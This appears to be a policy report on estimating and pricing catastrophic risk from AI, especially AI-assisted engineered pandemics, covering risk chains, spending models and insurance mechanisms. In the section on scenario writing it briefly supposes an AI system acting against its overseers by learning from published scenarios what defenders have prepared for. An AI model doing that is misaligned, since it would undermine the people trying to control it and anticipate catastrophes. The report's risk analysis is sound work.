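Researchers had used such chains for engineered pandemics before anyone applied them to AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the chance that bioweapons would cause human extinction. One of their chains begins with a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in US research on dangerous pathogens at 0.002% to 0.1%. They then:

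- doubled it to include deliberate misuse
- multiplied it by four, because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of such research, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year
- multiplied it by 1 in 10,000, the chance that such a pandemic leads to extinction, which gives between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million a year

Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year without AI falls within the 0.016% to 0.8% range. This supports his figure only mildly, because he counts lone attackers while Millett and Snyder-Beattie count research accidents and the misuse of research, and he also drew on Gryphon Scientific's work. The last step is the weakest, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and the final answer is proportional to it.

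They also tried two other methods. One extrapolates from the death tolls of past terrorist attacks, which follow a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack with over 5 billion deaths leads to extinction, the yearly risk is:

(5 billion)^−0.5 × 10% = 1.4 in a million

The other is an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, or roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. That is more than 10,000 times the lowest result from the Gryphon chain.

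To judge whether prevention is worthwhile, Millett and Snyder-Beattie divided its cost by the life-years it would save:

cost per life-year = cost ÷ (expected events × life-years lost per event × share of risk removed)

They assumed that spending $250 billion over a century on better health systems would remove 1% of the extinction risk, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 life-years, nearly all of them belonging to people not yet born. Using the survey's 2% estimate of that risk, each life-year saved would cost 12.5 cents. Using the lowest estimate from the Gryphon chain, it would cost about $1,600. Both would be excellent value, since rich countries commonly accept paying up to $100,000 per life-year.

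If policymakers discount future benefits at 5% a year, and so largely ignore distant generations, only the informal survey still gives an acceptable cost for prevention, at $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year. The other two methods give between $190,000 and $16 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves consider the survey unreliable, and they describe all their figures as initial guesses, useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

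### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Righetti's thresholds require purpose-built trials, while AI companies more often have benchmark scores. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could turn such scores into the probability for one stage of a chain. They studied cybercrime rather than biology, using a six-part chain much like Righetti's that ran from the number of criminal groups to the damage per attack. They chose the stage where criminals create working malware. An earlier study had estimated a 25% chance of success at this stage without AI.

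The researchers showed each expert five tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if their AI system could solve that task but nothing harder. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the AI systems of late 2024, and 40% to 65% for a system that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the chain changed, the higher range would multiply the expected loss by 1.6 to 2.6.

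Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' answers because of misunderstandings. Some participants also felt that the increasing difficulty of the tasks led them to give somewhat higher estimates. The most informative result was a disagreement between the two discussion groups. For the second-hardest task, the estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that an AI system with such skills would greatly help criminals who lacked them, while the second thought that solving tidy puzzles was weak evidence of how a system would perform in messy real operations.

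Better scores on the same kind of benchmark would not resolve that disagreement, and Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in the real world. They recommend trials that directly measure people's performance with AI, the same kind of measure Righetti uses to define his laboratory threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the use of benchmarks to every parameter in a chain, with estimates at five levels of AI capability. A chain with 30 parameters would need 150 estimates from each expert, so the extra detail requires many more subjective judgements.

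### Adaptation, dependence and scope

Unlike earthquakes, attackers respond to safeguards. Experts have long debated whether risk models developed for engineered systems suit terrorism. Righetti accounts for one kind of adaptation by raising the share of people who would try an attack when success becomes more likely, but he does not model attackers who switch to another AI system when one refuses to help. If half of the people blocked in the safeguard example switched, the benefit would fall from $95 billion a year to about $47 billion. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a constant yearly rate may be wrong in any particular decade even if it is right on average. For example, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

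Critics also point out that the stages are not independent. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if each one is conditional on the attacker having succeeded at the earlier stages, but people often forget to make that adjustment. Suppose that 10% of a group are technically able and 10% would evade the authorities. If the two traits are unrelated, 1% of the group have both. But if the able people are unusually careful, and half of them would evade the authorities, 5% have both. Repeating this error over many stages can make the final estimate far too low, which some forecasters call the multiple-stage fallacy.

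Righetti warned his reviewers about it and asked them for overall estimates that could differ from the product of their parameters. Several did, though the model's results were close to the overall estimates for the group. His treatment is only partly convincing. He assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower average skill of the people it newly enables, so he doesn't change the share of people whom nobody stops. He also suggests that future models should link ability to willingness, because someone with a 20% chance of success is more likely to spend months on an attempt than someone with a 1% chance.

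Righetti limited the model to lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. States and well-funded groups may already have the necessary skills, so AI might add less to their chance of success, though their attacks might be much larger. The model also leaves out accidents and AI systems that act without a human attacker. Righetti therefore suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that pass his thresholds. It is a lower bound only if his six parameters are about right. If the true share of people who would try is a tenth of his estimate, which is within his range, the loss from lone attackers falls to about $10 billion a year. The total could then be lower than $100 billion even with every other kind of attacker included.

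## What society should pay to avoid the risk

Expected-loss estimates such as Righetti's $100 billion a year assign a dollar value to deaths, but no sum can compensate people who have died. Jones therefore asks how much income a society should give up beforehand to make a catastrophe less likely. A government could budget for that amount, which, unlike the $1,000 trillion loss in the earlier invented example, can't exceed the society's income.

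He models existential risk from AI as a whole, meaning the chance that AI kills everyone. He names malicious use and superintelligent AI as possible causes. An AI-designed virus would be one route to extinction, but he gives no separate figure for it. His figures therefore cover more causes than an estimate for engineered pandemics would, but only outcomes in which everyone dies.

### The benchmark and the COVID-19 comparison

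In the example given earlier, Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, based on $10 million per life. The sum exceeds a year's output per head because it pays for the safety of a whole remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. People could also spread the payment over the period before the risk arrives:

- over twenty years: $5,000 a year, or about 6% of US output per head
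- over ten years: $10,000 a year, or about 12%

Jones supports these large sums by comparing them with the US response to COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

He admits the analogy has many limits. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. By his benchmark, avoiding a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of output per person is only $3,400. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44% of them.

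Another difference is that people who stayed at home in 2020 were largely protecting themselves from a virus they knew was circulating, while someone who pays for AI safety protects everybody from a danger that many people doubt exists. The comparison shows that a rich country can bear a loss of this size, but it's weak evidence that people would choose to pay as much to reduce the risk from AI.

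### Choosing between consumption and safety

In the January 2025 draft of his paper, Jones models a typical person who divides her income between consumption and mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk. She solves this problem:

maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

The person in the model has income y, of which she consumes c and spends x on mitigation. The wellbeing she gets from consumption is u(c). The chance of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises. V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of one period, which lasts ten years in the main version.

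She should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of mitigation, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Writing *s* for the share of income spent on mitigation, Jones rearranges the condition as:

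s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, and a 1% risk, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the best spending is about 1.8% of GDP.

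The full version also specifies how the risk responds to spending. Jones starts from a 1% chance of extinction. Half of that would remain however much society spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. He also changes one assumption at a time:

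| Change from the main version | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The main set uses extinction risks between 0% and 2%.

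| | Main set | Future people count too | Risk between 0% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In the main set, the best spending level is above zero but below 1% of GDP in only 1.8% of runs. The average of 8.1% combines many runs in which society should spend a great deal with a third in which it should spend nothing, so it describes the best policy in hardly any of them.

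Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones gives an approximate test, in which the best spending is zero if this product is less than 1:

effectiveness × years of spending × value of the removable risk

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. The removable risk is 0.5%, and a life saved ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption today, so removing all of that risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is well above 1, so some spending is justified. The best spending would be zero if mitigation were one-fifth as effective, which would lower the product to 0.6, or if the initial risk were 0.1%, which would lower it to 0.3.

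### A problem with the units

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the benchmark of $100,000 for each percentage point of risk. For an average American, the two sides of the account are:

- cost: 15.8% × $85,000 × 10 years = $134,000
- benefit: 0.33% × $10 million = $33,000

The person pays about four times what the safety is worth to her. The draft appears to mix units. The test above multiplies by ten because ten years of spending buy more safety than one year. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much, and the model seems to include only one year of lost consumption.

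Charging for all ten years removes the factor of ten from the test, which leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The best spending would then be zero in the main version and in most of the simulations. A result of 15.8% would require an extinction risk of 10%, and 8.3% would require a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The model therefore still supports very large spending if one accepts those answers, but it doesn't seem to if one thinks the risk is 1%.

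The simple benchmark avoids this problem because it compares a total payment with a total reduction in risk. It is also easy to apply to smaller risks. The 12,000 deaths a year that Righetti attributes to AI come to 1.5 per million people. At $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $15 per person per year. The same value of life gives $10,000 per person per year for removing a 1% extinction risk spread over a decade. A government that used Jones's spending shares to set a budget for preventing AI-assisted attacks would therefore be budgeting for a risk several hundred times larger than the one Righetti estimates.

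### Several catastrophes at once

A society faces more than one possible catastrophe. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that governments can't judge the projects to prevent them one by one, because doing them all may be a mistake even if each is worth its cost on its own.

Suppose that an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war each have a 1% yearly chance of permanently halving everybody's consumption, and that each could strike more than once. Averting either one completely would cost 22% of consumption every year. (These numbers are invented, and extreme enough to make the effect visible.) Define hardship as 1 ÷ consumption, so that it doubles when consumption halves. Impatience and ordinary economic growth together reduce the weight of future hardship by 5% a year, while each catastrophe that still threatens raises expected hardship by 1% a year. Total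 hardship over all future years is then:

| | Before paying for projects | After paying for projects |
|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 ÷ 3% = 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Avert one | 1 ÷ 4% = 25 | 25 ÷ 0.78 = 32.1 |
| Avert both | 1 ÷ 5% = 20 | 20 ÷ 0.78² = 32.9 |

The best choice is to avert only one catastrophe. Averting either one alone is worth up to 25% of consumption, but once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only 20%, which is less than it costs. Averting the first makes the expected future richer, and richer people gain less from protecting their consumption. If each project cost only 1% of consumption, both would easily be worth doing. But at the scale of spending that Jones discusses, a government that set separate budgets for AI, nuclear war and pandemics could spend far too much in total.

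*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) added deaths to the calculation. They count differently from a general loss of consumption because a death takes away one person's entire future, while the general loss makes everyone somewhat poorer. If about 40 years of remaining life are worth 180 years of consumption, as in Jones's numbers, each year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. A pandemic that killed 1% of the population would then be equivalent to losing 1.8 years of consumption per head, compared with only 0.4 for a permanent 1% cut in everybody's consumption. In a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh similarly concludes from Martin and Pindyck's work that a catastrophe can do far more harm than the expected loss of consumption suggests,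 especially once an analyst values the lives lost.

Deaths can also reverse the relationship between projects, making each worth slightly more when the other goes ahead. Suppose the pandemic and the nuclear war each have a single 10% chance of killing everyone, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Averting only the pandemic raises that to 90%, a gain of 9 percentage points. If society has already averted the war, averting the pandemic raises survival from 90% to 100%, a gain of 10 points. The gain is larger because the people saved from the pandemic no longer risk dying in the war. Jones notes that his model could include such competing risks by discounting the future more heavily.

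### The benefits of AI

Jones's spending model takes the development of AI as given. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he considered whether AI would be worth having if it raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a result he describes as surprising.

The measure of wellbeing in his newer model helps to explain this. On that measure, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 4.5 units, and a year of life with unlimited consumption is worth only 5.5, because each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A person who cared only about her own expected wellbeing would accept these risks of immediate death:

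- for unlimited consumption and the same lifespan: up to 1 − 4.5 ÷ 5.5 = 18%
- for today's consumption and twice the remaining lifespan: up to 1 − 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

Both figures are too high to use in real decisions because they ignore discounting and assume that AI delivers its benefits at once. They still show that a longer life can justify more risk than any amount of money could.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, studies the same trade-off. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and the estimates they collected from researchers and industry figures range from zero to well above 10%. Leigh summarises their results in the Australian Treasury lecture as showing that even a low chance of catastrophe can justify substantial investment in safety, and that under some assumptions people would prefer not to develop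 the technology at all. He compares the technology to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing with all of them on it.

If AI makes people richer and longer-lived, they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so V is larger and the best spending on mitigation rises. Economists disagree about what this implies for the pace of development. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be best because it shortens the period in which society is advanced enough to face high risks but too poor to spend enough on safety. He also cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delay can be best if the harm is irreversible.

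The conflict between growth and safety may be milder for AI-enabled pandemics than these models imply, because they mostly treat AI as one technology that brings both growth and danger. A safeguard that stopped attackers from getting help without restricting medical researchers would reduce the danger with little loss of the benefits.

### Small risks and extinction

Critics can object that a value taken from small risks at work does not apply to the death of everyone. Part of this objection is that, as noted earlier, a constant VSL fails once the payment takes up a large share of income. Jones's model accounts for this by making a dollar four times as valuable to a person whose consumption has halved. The full calculation gives a best spending share of 15.8%, compared with 40% from a shortcut that ignores this effect.

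The other part of the objection is harder to answer. The $10 million figure comes from studies of people who risk their own lives while their families and countries carry on. Extinction would also destroy whatever those people hoped to leave behind. Most people would presumably pay more to prevent that than to prevent their own death alone, so $10 million would then be too low, but no labour market offers a way to measure how much more they would pay. The 1% probability is also a judgement about something that has never happened, unlike a construction worker's risk of death, which statisticians have measured.

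### Future generations

Jones leaves future generations out of his main results so that those results do not depend on a contested moral view. When he adds modest altruism, counting only as many future people as are alive today, optimal spending nearly doubles. But in the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh quotes an estimate that future people could outnumber everyone born so far by a billion billion to one. An analyst who gave them all full weight could justify almost any sacrifice for a slightly better chance of survival.

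Leigh connects the disagreement to two positions in moral philosophy. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing in total, so extinction also destroys the value of all the lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody living, and people who never exist lose nothing. He finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no moral value. He also warns against discounting lives at the rates economists use for income, because at 5% a year Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today.

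Future generations are a strong reason to prevent extinction but a much weaker reason to prevent most engineered pandemics, including those that Righetti and the macroeconomists have costed. Even the larger pandemic in Stix and colleagues' report would leave most people alive, and their descendants would still exist unless civilisation failed to recover.

### What the money would buy

Nobody knows how much safety a given amount of spending would produce. In the simulations, spending a year's GDP is therefore equally likely to eliminate any share of the removable risk from 0% to 99%. Jones does not specify what society would buy. During COVID-19, the main way to reduce the risk was to shut down part of the economy. The nearest equivalent for AI might be slower development, whose cost would be lost growth rather than direct spending.

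Spending as much as his results suggest would also be hard to organise. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that US investment in AI will be 1.8% of GDP in 2026 and 2.8% in 2028. Spending 8% of GDP on mitigation would be more than four times the 2026 figure. Safety researchers probably couldn't use that much money well.

For pandemics, the shape of Jones's curve may matter more than its overall level. The curve assumes that spending 0.1% of a year's US GDP, about $30 billion, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk, which excludes the possibility that cheap measures could remove much more. If a few cheap measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, did remove a large part of the risk, they would be worth funding even where the model's best spending is zero. Governments would do better to estimate the effect of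 each measure than to choose a share of GDP first and then look for ways to spend it.

### Economists' views

Leigh's main argument in the Australian Treasury lecture is that governments and markets will spend too little on survival. If one country reduces the risk, every other country benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. AI companies earn money from more capable systems but capture little of the benefit from safer ones. Future people can't vote or buy insurance. A government that prevents a pandemic also has nothing to show voters, who can't tell that one would otherwise have happened. These arguments support increasing spending but don't establish by how much.

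Other economists have been more concerned about financial risk. Weldon wrote the Clark Center Forum column in September 2026, after some current and former Anthropic employees said publicly that an AI disaster could wipe out humanity. He noted that cynics could see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. He then discussed the danger to the wider economy from the AI investment boom, with its high valuations and complicated financing. The Clark Center polled economists on how worrying that danger is, so the poll did not test Jones's case for spending on extinction risk. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey about growth, several economists named existential risk among the extreme outcomes that could affect GDP, particularly if AI advances rapidly.

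## Asking insurers to cost imagined scenarios

All the estimates so far begin with an event that somebody has already described. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI. The worst events have not happened, many have never been imagined, and an analyst can't assign a probability to an event nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose that institutions routinely write catastrophe scenarios and pass each one to underwriters, the insurance professionals who decide which risks to cover and at what price.

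With AI, the analyst may not know what the harmful event would be, let alone how often it would happen. In medicine, a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat.

Past data can also mislead because people assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. Someone who made this assumption about coronaviruses in 2019 would have planned for another SARS, not for COVID-19.

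### Writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their procedure is meant to move events out of the unknown group before they happen:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario, including who acts, in what order, and where somebody could have prevented the loss.
2. Underwriters estimate the scenario's probability and its cost.
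3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any real events that have happened in the meantime.
4. The agency combines everything into a new estimate of the total risk and publishes it with the scenario.
5. The agency writes another scenario, and continues for as long as the expected benefit of one more exceeds its cost.

The formal model uses a standard insurance assumption, that catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate. An analyst who skips the exercise might still allow for an imagined event, with probability π. The paper's main result is that, on average, she underestimates the loss from each such event by:

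shortfall = (1 − π) × frequency × severity

Suppose an analyst's list contains only the invented pandemic used earlier. A scenario writer then proposes another, in which a new pathogen spreads while hospitals are still full from the last one. The underwriters give it these (also invented) values:

| | Yearly chance | Severity | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic already on the list | 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
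| Omitted scenario | 0.1% | $60 trillion | $60 billion |
| Both | | | $160 billion |

If the analyst had a 25% chance of allowing for the omitted scenario anyway, her average shortfall is 0.75 × $60 billion = $45 billion a year. She also underestimates how large the loss could be in a bad year. Adding the scenario raises the average loss by 60% but more than doubles the standard deviation of the yearly loss, from about $1 trillion to $2.1 trillion.

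The result is true almost by construction, because it measures the shortfall against the scenario-writers' own estimate, and the model assumes that nobody who skipped the exercise could produce a better one. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors about severity average out to zero, although, as the paper acknowledges, there is no real event to check them against. If the underwriters had put the chance of the omitted scenario at 0.3% when it was really 0.1%, the total would be $280 billion, which is $120 billion too high. Leaving the scenario out would have made the total only $60 billion too low. In general, adding a scenario improves the total only if the underwriters' figure for it is less than twice the true one. Righetti's reviewers typically gave ranges for the death toll that spanned a factor of 1,000, so an error of that size would not be surprising.

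It is also hard to assign a useful probability to a detailed scenario. The US government once asked insurers to cost a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. The detail helps an underwriter estimate the damage, but the chance of exactly that event is practically zero. To get a useful probability, an analyst has to decide how many similar events the scenario represents. If each of 10,000 variants has a 1 in 10 million chance, the group has a 0.1% chance, but defining the group differently would change the result.

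Carpenter and colleagues expect the procedure to calm people as well as alarm them, because underwriters who did not write a frightening scenario can give it a low probability. But if the underwriters are anxious too, a single lurid scenario could push the estimate past the point at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds.

The model also treats catastrophes as independent, whereas a successful attack may inspire others. Publishing scenarios could show attackers, or an AI system acting against its overseers, what people have and have not prepared for, so the paper suggests keeping some private. This seems manageable for pandemics, since an underwriter needs to know how many people fall ill, where and for how long, but not how the pathogen was made.

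### The terrorism data call

A version of this exercise already exists for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the government share the largest losses. Under the 2025 terms given in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), federal payments could begin once insured losses passed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first paid a deductible of 20% of its relevant premiums, and the government then paid 80% of the remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $1.2 billion in losses would have paid a $200 million deductible plus 20% of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in total. The government would have paid the other $800 million.

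Every year the Treasury also runs a data call, in which insurers report on their terrorism cover and estimate their losses from an invented attack. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how it works. Participation has been mandatory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so. Estimates suggest more than 700 insurers took part in 2017. But small insurers receive a form without the questions about the invented attack, according to PolicyRisk's *Insurers, Time to Report Your 2025 Terrorism Coverage Data to Treasury*.

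In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into a group of data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer estimates the claims on its own policies, including property damage, business losses and disability. It then works out how much would fall within its deductible, how much it would share with the government, and how much the government would pay. An outside firm adds up the estimates and passes the anonymised totals to the Treasury.

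One modelled attack on nuclear power plants released a lot of radioactive material and caused total losses of more than $240 billion. Neither insurers nor the government have to pay for losses above the programme's yearly cap of $100 billion. If the whole loss were insured, victims would bear at least $140 billion of it.

The federal government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year on the whole programme, although this presumably excludes the time insurers' staff spend on their answers.

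*Dark Speculation* requires estimates of both how likely an attack is and how much it would cost, but insurers answering the data call estimate only the cost. The same questions about an engineered pandemic would produce another cost estimate without a probability, like Stix and colleagues' $120 trillion, though much better supported.

### A data call for AI

In the August essay, Carpenter and colleagues propose that the US government set up a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They point out that war-gamers already write such scenarios but do not systematically cost them, and that insurers have the actuaries and computers to do so. Lloyd's runs its own exercises, but only 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023, whereas a government can compel nearly the whole industry to respond.

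They concede that AI catastrophes may be far larger than anything in the terrorism programme, perhaps global, and that one could set off others. They give three reasons to try anyway:

- The harm from an AI-assisted attack would resemble harm that insurers already cost in scenarios without AI.
- In the autumn of 2001, terrorism also seemed impossible to insure, and a thriving market now exists.
- Any policy for AI will have to grow with the technology, and this one is cheap to start.

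The first reason is persuasive for pandemics. A pathogen does the same damage whether or not an AI system helped make it, and insurers already have catastrophe models for natural outbreaks. The comparison with 2001 is weaker, because the terrorism insurance market grew up with a government promise to share the worst losses. That market shows that insurers will sell cover when someone else takes the extreme risk, but not that they can price that risk.

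The essay also claims that having money at stake disciplines underwriters. That is true of the policies they sell, but a wrong answer in a data call loses them no money directly, and they would have even less at stake in a pandemic that their policies excluded. Hundreds of responses also do not amount to hundreds of independent judgements. Moody's, a risk analytics firm, is developing a tool for sorting the losses in these scenarios. If most insurers came to rely on one company's loss model, any error in it would affect the whole total.

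Congress could not simply add AI to the existing programme. It pays only for events that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, which would presumably rule out a laboratory accident or an AI system that acted without a human attacker. The think tank FDD (2026) raised a similar problem in a comment to the Treasury in May. It argued that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses companies want to insure, and that cyber risk needs a separate federal reinsurance programme. (Reinsurance is insurance for insurers.)

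### What insured loss leaves out

Insurers know most about the losses they would have to pay, which are a small part of the total losses in a pandemic. In AIR Worldwide's influenza event, life insurers pay $76 billion for nearly 23 million deaths. At Fan and colleagues' average of $580,000 per death, those deaths are a loss of $13 trillion, of which life insurance would cover about 0.6%. At $10 million per death, it would cover 0.03%.

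The terrorism data call would capture even less. U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call*, the form for larger insurers, lists twelve lines of commercial insurance, including fire, marine, aircraft and workers' compensation, but not life or health insurance. Workers' compensation might pay for a nurse who caught the disease on a ward, but no listed line would pay for a retired person who caught it from a neighbour.

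Most lost output is uninsured too. Business-interruption cover usually pays when physical damage, such as a fire, closes a firm's premises. A restaurant that loses its customers to a pandemic has no such damage. Many commercial policies also exclude losses from viruses, and the Treasury's form has separate columns for cover that does not exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological risks.

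Insurers are also starting to exclude AI. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers had applied by August 2026 to exclude AI from standard corporate policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers, including AIG, have permission but have not yet used it, and some policies still cover bodily injury caused by a faulty AI product. But in July the firm that drafts standard policy wording confirmed it was working on further exclusions, for AI systems that act on their own.

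Exclusions reduce the insured loss without reducing the harm. If every insurer excluded AI, the insured loss from an AI-enabled pandemic would fall towards zero, and a data call that recorded only insured losses would make the pandemic look less costly even though its victims had lost their cover. An AI data call would therefore need to cover the whole loss, insured or not. Insurers could still estimate illness, claims and damage to firms, but economists would have to add the lost output and the value of the deaths.

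### Losses that strike everywhere at once

Insurance works because most policyholders do not claim in the same year. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year:

| | Losses are independent | Losses all happen together |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a typical year | $70 million to $130 million | Zero |
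| Claims in the worst case in 100 years | About $125 million | $10 billion |

The average loss is the same in both columns. With independent losses, the insurer can pay nearly every year's claims out of premiums and a modest reserve. If the losses all happen together, it must have $10 billion available at all times, and premiums equal to the average loss would take a century to reach that sum. Insurers normally spread such risks around the world, since a hurricane in Florida does not make an earthquake in Japan more likely. But a pandemic strikes both places, and it can reduce the value of the insurer's investments at the same time.

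AI adds a similar problem of its own, because thousands of firms use the same few models. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. CSIS compares this with terrorism, nuclear accidents and pandemics, which it describes as risks that private insurers have covered only with government support. (Its examples are all nuclear or terrorist.)

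Insurance cover for AI is correspondingly small. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, which would be enough for 30 deaths valued at $10 million each.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered government backstop but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. In a version sketched in July by insurers and researchers, some of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, private insurance would pay first, up to about $500 million, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions and then the government. A $30 billion fund would cover 0.3% of the losses from the imagined $10 trillion pandemic. Taxpayers would have to bear nearly all the rest, unless Congress capped their share and left victims to bear the losses above the cap.

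### Whether anyone can price the risk

Insurers have long judged new risks by nine criteria, and the Geneva Association, an industry think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI fails three of them. Two of the failures concern the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI. CSIS describes the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another, but the problem in both cases is a lack of stable data. CSIS's examples of losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so underwriters have no typical loss on which to base a premium.

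The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that such worries "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about chatbot lawsuits, which will soon be numerous enough to provide data. Their reasoning does not extend to engineered pandemics, because insurers cannot wait for a series of them to learn what premium to charge.

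Even so, an insurer that declines to cover a pandemic because it could not pay the claims may still have a reasonable estimate of how large they would be. Underwriters have no special advantage in estimating the probability of an engineered pandemic, because it depends on the intentions of attackers and the behaviour of AI systems.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more capital than insurers, and catastrophe bonds already pass some hurricane and earthquake risk to them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI risk. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and an AI developer would pay them a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the money would help pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

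The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would want a further four to six times that amount for taking on such a poorly understood risk:

- coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year
- total payments = 5 developers × $10 million = $50 million a year
- cover = $50 million ÷ (10% to 14%) = roughly $350 million to $500 million

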